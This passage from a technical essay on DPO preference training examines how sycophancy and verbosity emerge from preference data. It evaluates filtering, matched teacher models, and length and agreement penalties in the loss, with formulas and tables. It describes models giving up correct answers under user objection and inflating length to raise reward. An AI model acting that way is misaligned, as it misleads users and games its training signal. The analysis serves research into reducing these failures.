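They conclude that the signal is diffuse, with many pairs each contributing a little and no small group responsible. Suppose every pair pushes the model towards giving in by 0.02 units, and everything else in the pair adds a random push with a standard deviation of 1. A single pair's score is then almost useless as evidence of what that pair contributes. But when 125,000 pairs are averaged, the standard deviation of the random part falls to about 0.003, so the 0.02 push is easy to detect. Training combines all the pairs, so it can pick up a signal that a filter scoring them one at a time would miss.

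A second selection method gave similar results. Blank and colleagues wrote a system prompt telling the model to yield to social pressure, and scored each pair by how much more this prompt raised the probability of the preferred answer than that of the rejected one. With Olmo 3's standard recipe, training on the 25,000 highest-scoring pairs produced no more sycophancy than training on 25,000 random ones. Removing the highest-scoring pairs didn't help either, though the same method did work on an older preference dataset.

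The filter's failure is weaker evidence that the signal is diffuse than it seems, because the filter was not an exact copy of the original. Xiao and Aranguri took all activations from the SFT checkpoint, whereas Blank and colleagues, according to their formulas, took the DPO answers' activations from the DPO model. Their behaviour vector for sycophancy therefore also includes changes in how the model processes text, which the vectors for the training pairs can't match. The sycophancy test also used single-letter answers, which have little in common with the long answers in the preference data. Stronger evidence for a diffuse signal is that random subsets of the data also produced sycophancy, and larger subsets produced more.

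### Choosing teachers instead of pairs

If no particular group of pairs causes the side effect, the remaining option is to change the source of all the pairs. Blank and colleagues suggest taking the preferred and rejected answers from models that are about equally sycophantic. Under their theory, the student learns the difference between its teachers, so equally sycophantic teachers should leave no difference in sycophancy to learn. In practice, they propose letting a judge choose among answers from a large pool of models.

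They did not test this as a remedy, but comparing some of their existing student models comes close to a test. The table shows how often each model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected without suggesting another. The SFT checkpoint did so 12.5% of the time and scored 56.3% on MMLU.

| Preferred teacher | Rejected teacher | Student | Student's MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | 38.1% | 57.7% |
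| Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | 24.5% | 57.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B (26.3%) | Llama 3.2 1B (24.2%) | 21.9% | 57.0% |
| OLMo 2 32B (27.1%) | OLMo 2 7B (46.4%) | 11.9% | 57.6% |

The teachers in the second and third rows are closely matched, and sycophancy still nearly doubled. Matching probably helps compared with the first row, but it doesn't prevent the increase. The last row looks more promising. Its preferred teacher is more capable and less sycophantic than the rejected one, and the student was no more sycophantic than the SFT checkpoint. But this is only one pair of teachers, and MMLU is a poor measure of whether the student became more useful.

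### A length term in the DPO loss

Verbosity is much easier to target, because anyone can count tokens. Park and colleagues, in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, subtract a small penalty $\rho$ for each token from the reward. Repeating the derivation of DPO with the reward $r(x,y) - \rho|y|$ gives

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\Delta + \rho\,(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)\Big]$$

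The new term attributes part of each preference to length, so the model learns less from pairs in which the longer answer won and more from pairs in which the shorter one did. With $\rho = 0.01$ and a preferred answer 100 tokens longer than the rejected one, the extra term is 1, and the pair's gradient has a weight of 0.27 at the start of training instead of the usual 0.5. If the preferred answer is 100 tokens shorter, the weight is 0.73.

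The covariance rule shows how large the penalty has to be. If length and reward are jointly normal, average length stays constant when length no longer correlates with the penalized reward, which happens at

$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(|y|, r)}{\mathrm{Var}(|y|)}$$

In the earlier example, where 100 extra tokens went with 0.1 more reward, the penalty is 0.001 per token. β does not appear in the formula, so under these assumptions the same penalty works for an update of any size. The penalty also removes the part of the reward that length predicts. If the correlation between length and reward is 0.72, as Singhal and colleagues found on one dataset, the ideal model would keep about 69% of the gain in reward at the same KL distance.

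The penalty greatly shortened answers. At the same β, win rates rose slightly on dialogues and fell slightly on summaries, but neither change was statistically significant. In a fairer comparison, between models with answers of the same length, penalized models at small β had win rates close to 20% higher on dialogues and 15% higher on summaries than ordinary DPO models at β = 0.5.

The most relevant result comes from the two-epoch run on the dialogues, where ordinary DPO soon stopped improving. With the length term, answers grew little or not at all, and the win rate rose steadily throughout. The final model had a higher win rate than the ordinary one, with answers almost half as long and less than 40% of the KL distance. Longer training helped again once length was no longer an easy way to reduce the loss.

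That result comes from one run of a small model. Rafailov and colleagues later found that win rates can still peak and then decline with a length penalty, so the penalty does not reliably prevent overoptimization. But other length corrections have also preserved the gain. The method in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, which separates length from content when computing an answer's likelihood, made answers 10 to 40% shorter and improved performance, especially in reasoning.

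### A penalty on agreement

Shapira and colleagues derived a similar correction for sycophancy. They look for the model closest in KL distance to the ordinary ideal solution, among all models that agree with a false belief no more often than the starting model does. The answer is to subtract a fixed amount from the reward of every agreeing answer:

$$\lambda^* = \max\!\left\{0,\; \beta \log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

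Here $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average weights $e^{r/\beta}$ of agreeing and correcting answers. Subtracting $\lambda$ from an agreeing answer's reward multiplies its weight by $e^{-\lambda/\beta}$, and $\lambda^*$ is the value of $\lambda$ that makes the two averages equal. With a constant reward gap of 0.5, $m_1/m_0$ is $e^{0.5/\beta}$, so $\lambda^*$ is 0.5 for every $\beta$.

The correction changes only the balance between answers that agree with the user and answers that correct the user. Within each group, the better answers keep their full advantage, so most of the gain should remain. In the worked example at β = 0.25, the sycophantic share stays at 20% instead of rising to 65%. The expected reward is about 0.22 lower, and all of that difference is reward for agreeing.

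When one group's rewards vary more than the other's, the right penalty depends on the size of the update. In the earlier example, where agreeing answers scored 0.2 less on average but their rewards varied more, no penalty is needed down to β = 0.25. At β = 0.1, where the update is larger, a penalty of 0.3 is needed. A penalty tuned on a small update could therefore be too weak for a larger one.

Shapira and colleagues proved that their correction is optimal in this sense, but did not train a model with it. They cite Papadatos and Freedman, who subtracted a measure of agreement from the reward and got less sycophantic answers from best-of-N sampling. A separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical, so for real training they suggest one penalty for all prompts with a false belief. This only guarantees that sycophancy doesn't rise on average.

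Either version needs a reliable way to detect agreement, such as a model judge or a probe of the activations, and it also has to know when the user is wrong. Agreement is often implicit, so detectors will make mistakes, and larger updates exploit those mistakes more. Suppose a detector misses 10% of agreeing answers in the example with a constant gap of 0.5, where the starting share is 20%:

| β | No penalty | Perfect detector | Detector that misses 10% |
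|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 20% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 20% | 23% |
| 0.25 | 65% | 20% | 29% |
| 0.1 | 97% | 20% | 80% |

For small updates, the imperfect detector works nearly as well as the perfect one. But at β = 0.1, the answers it misses are weighted about 150 times as heavily as the rest, so they dominate.

Even a perfect detector might not have helped with Olmo 3. Park and colleagues' derivation works for any measurable penalty, so one could replace the length term in the DPO loss with an agreement term. That term would change training only on pairs in which one answer agrees with a false belief more than the other does. Blank and colleagues found agreement of any kind in only about 6% of Olmo 3's preferred answers and 6% of its rejected ones, so the term would be zero for nearly all pairs, and training on them would be ordinary DPO.
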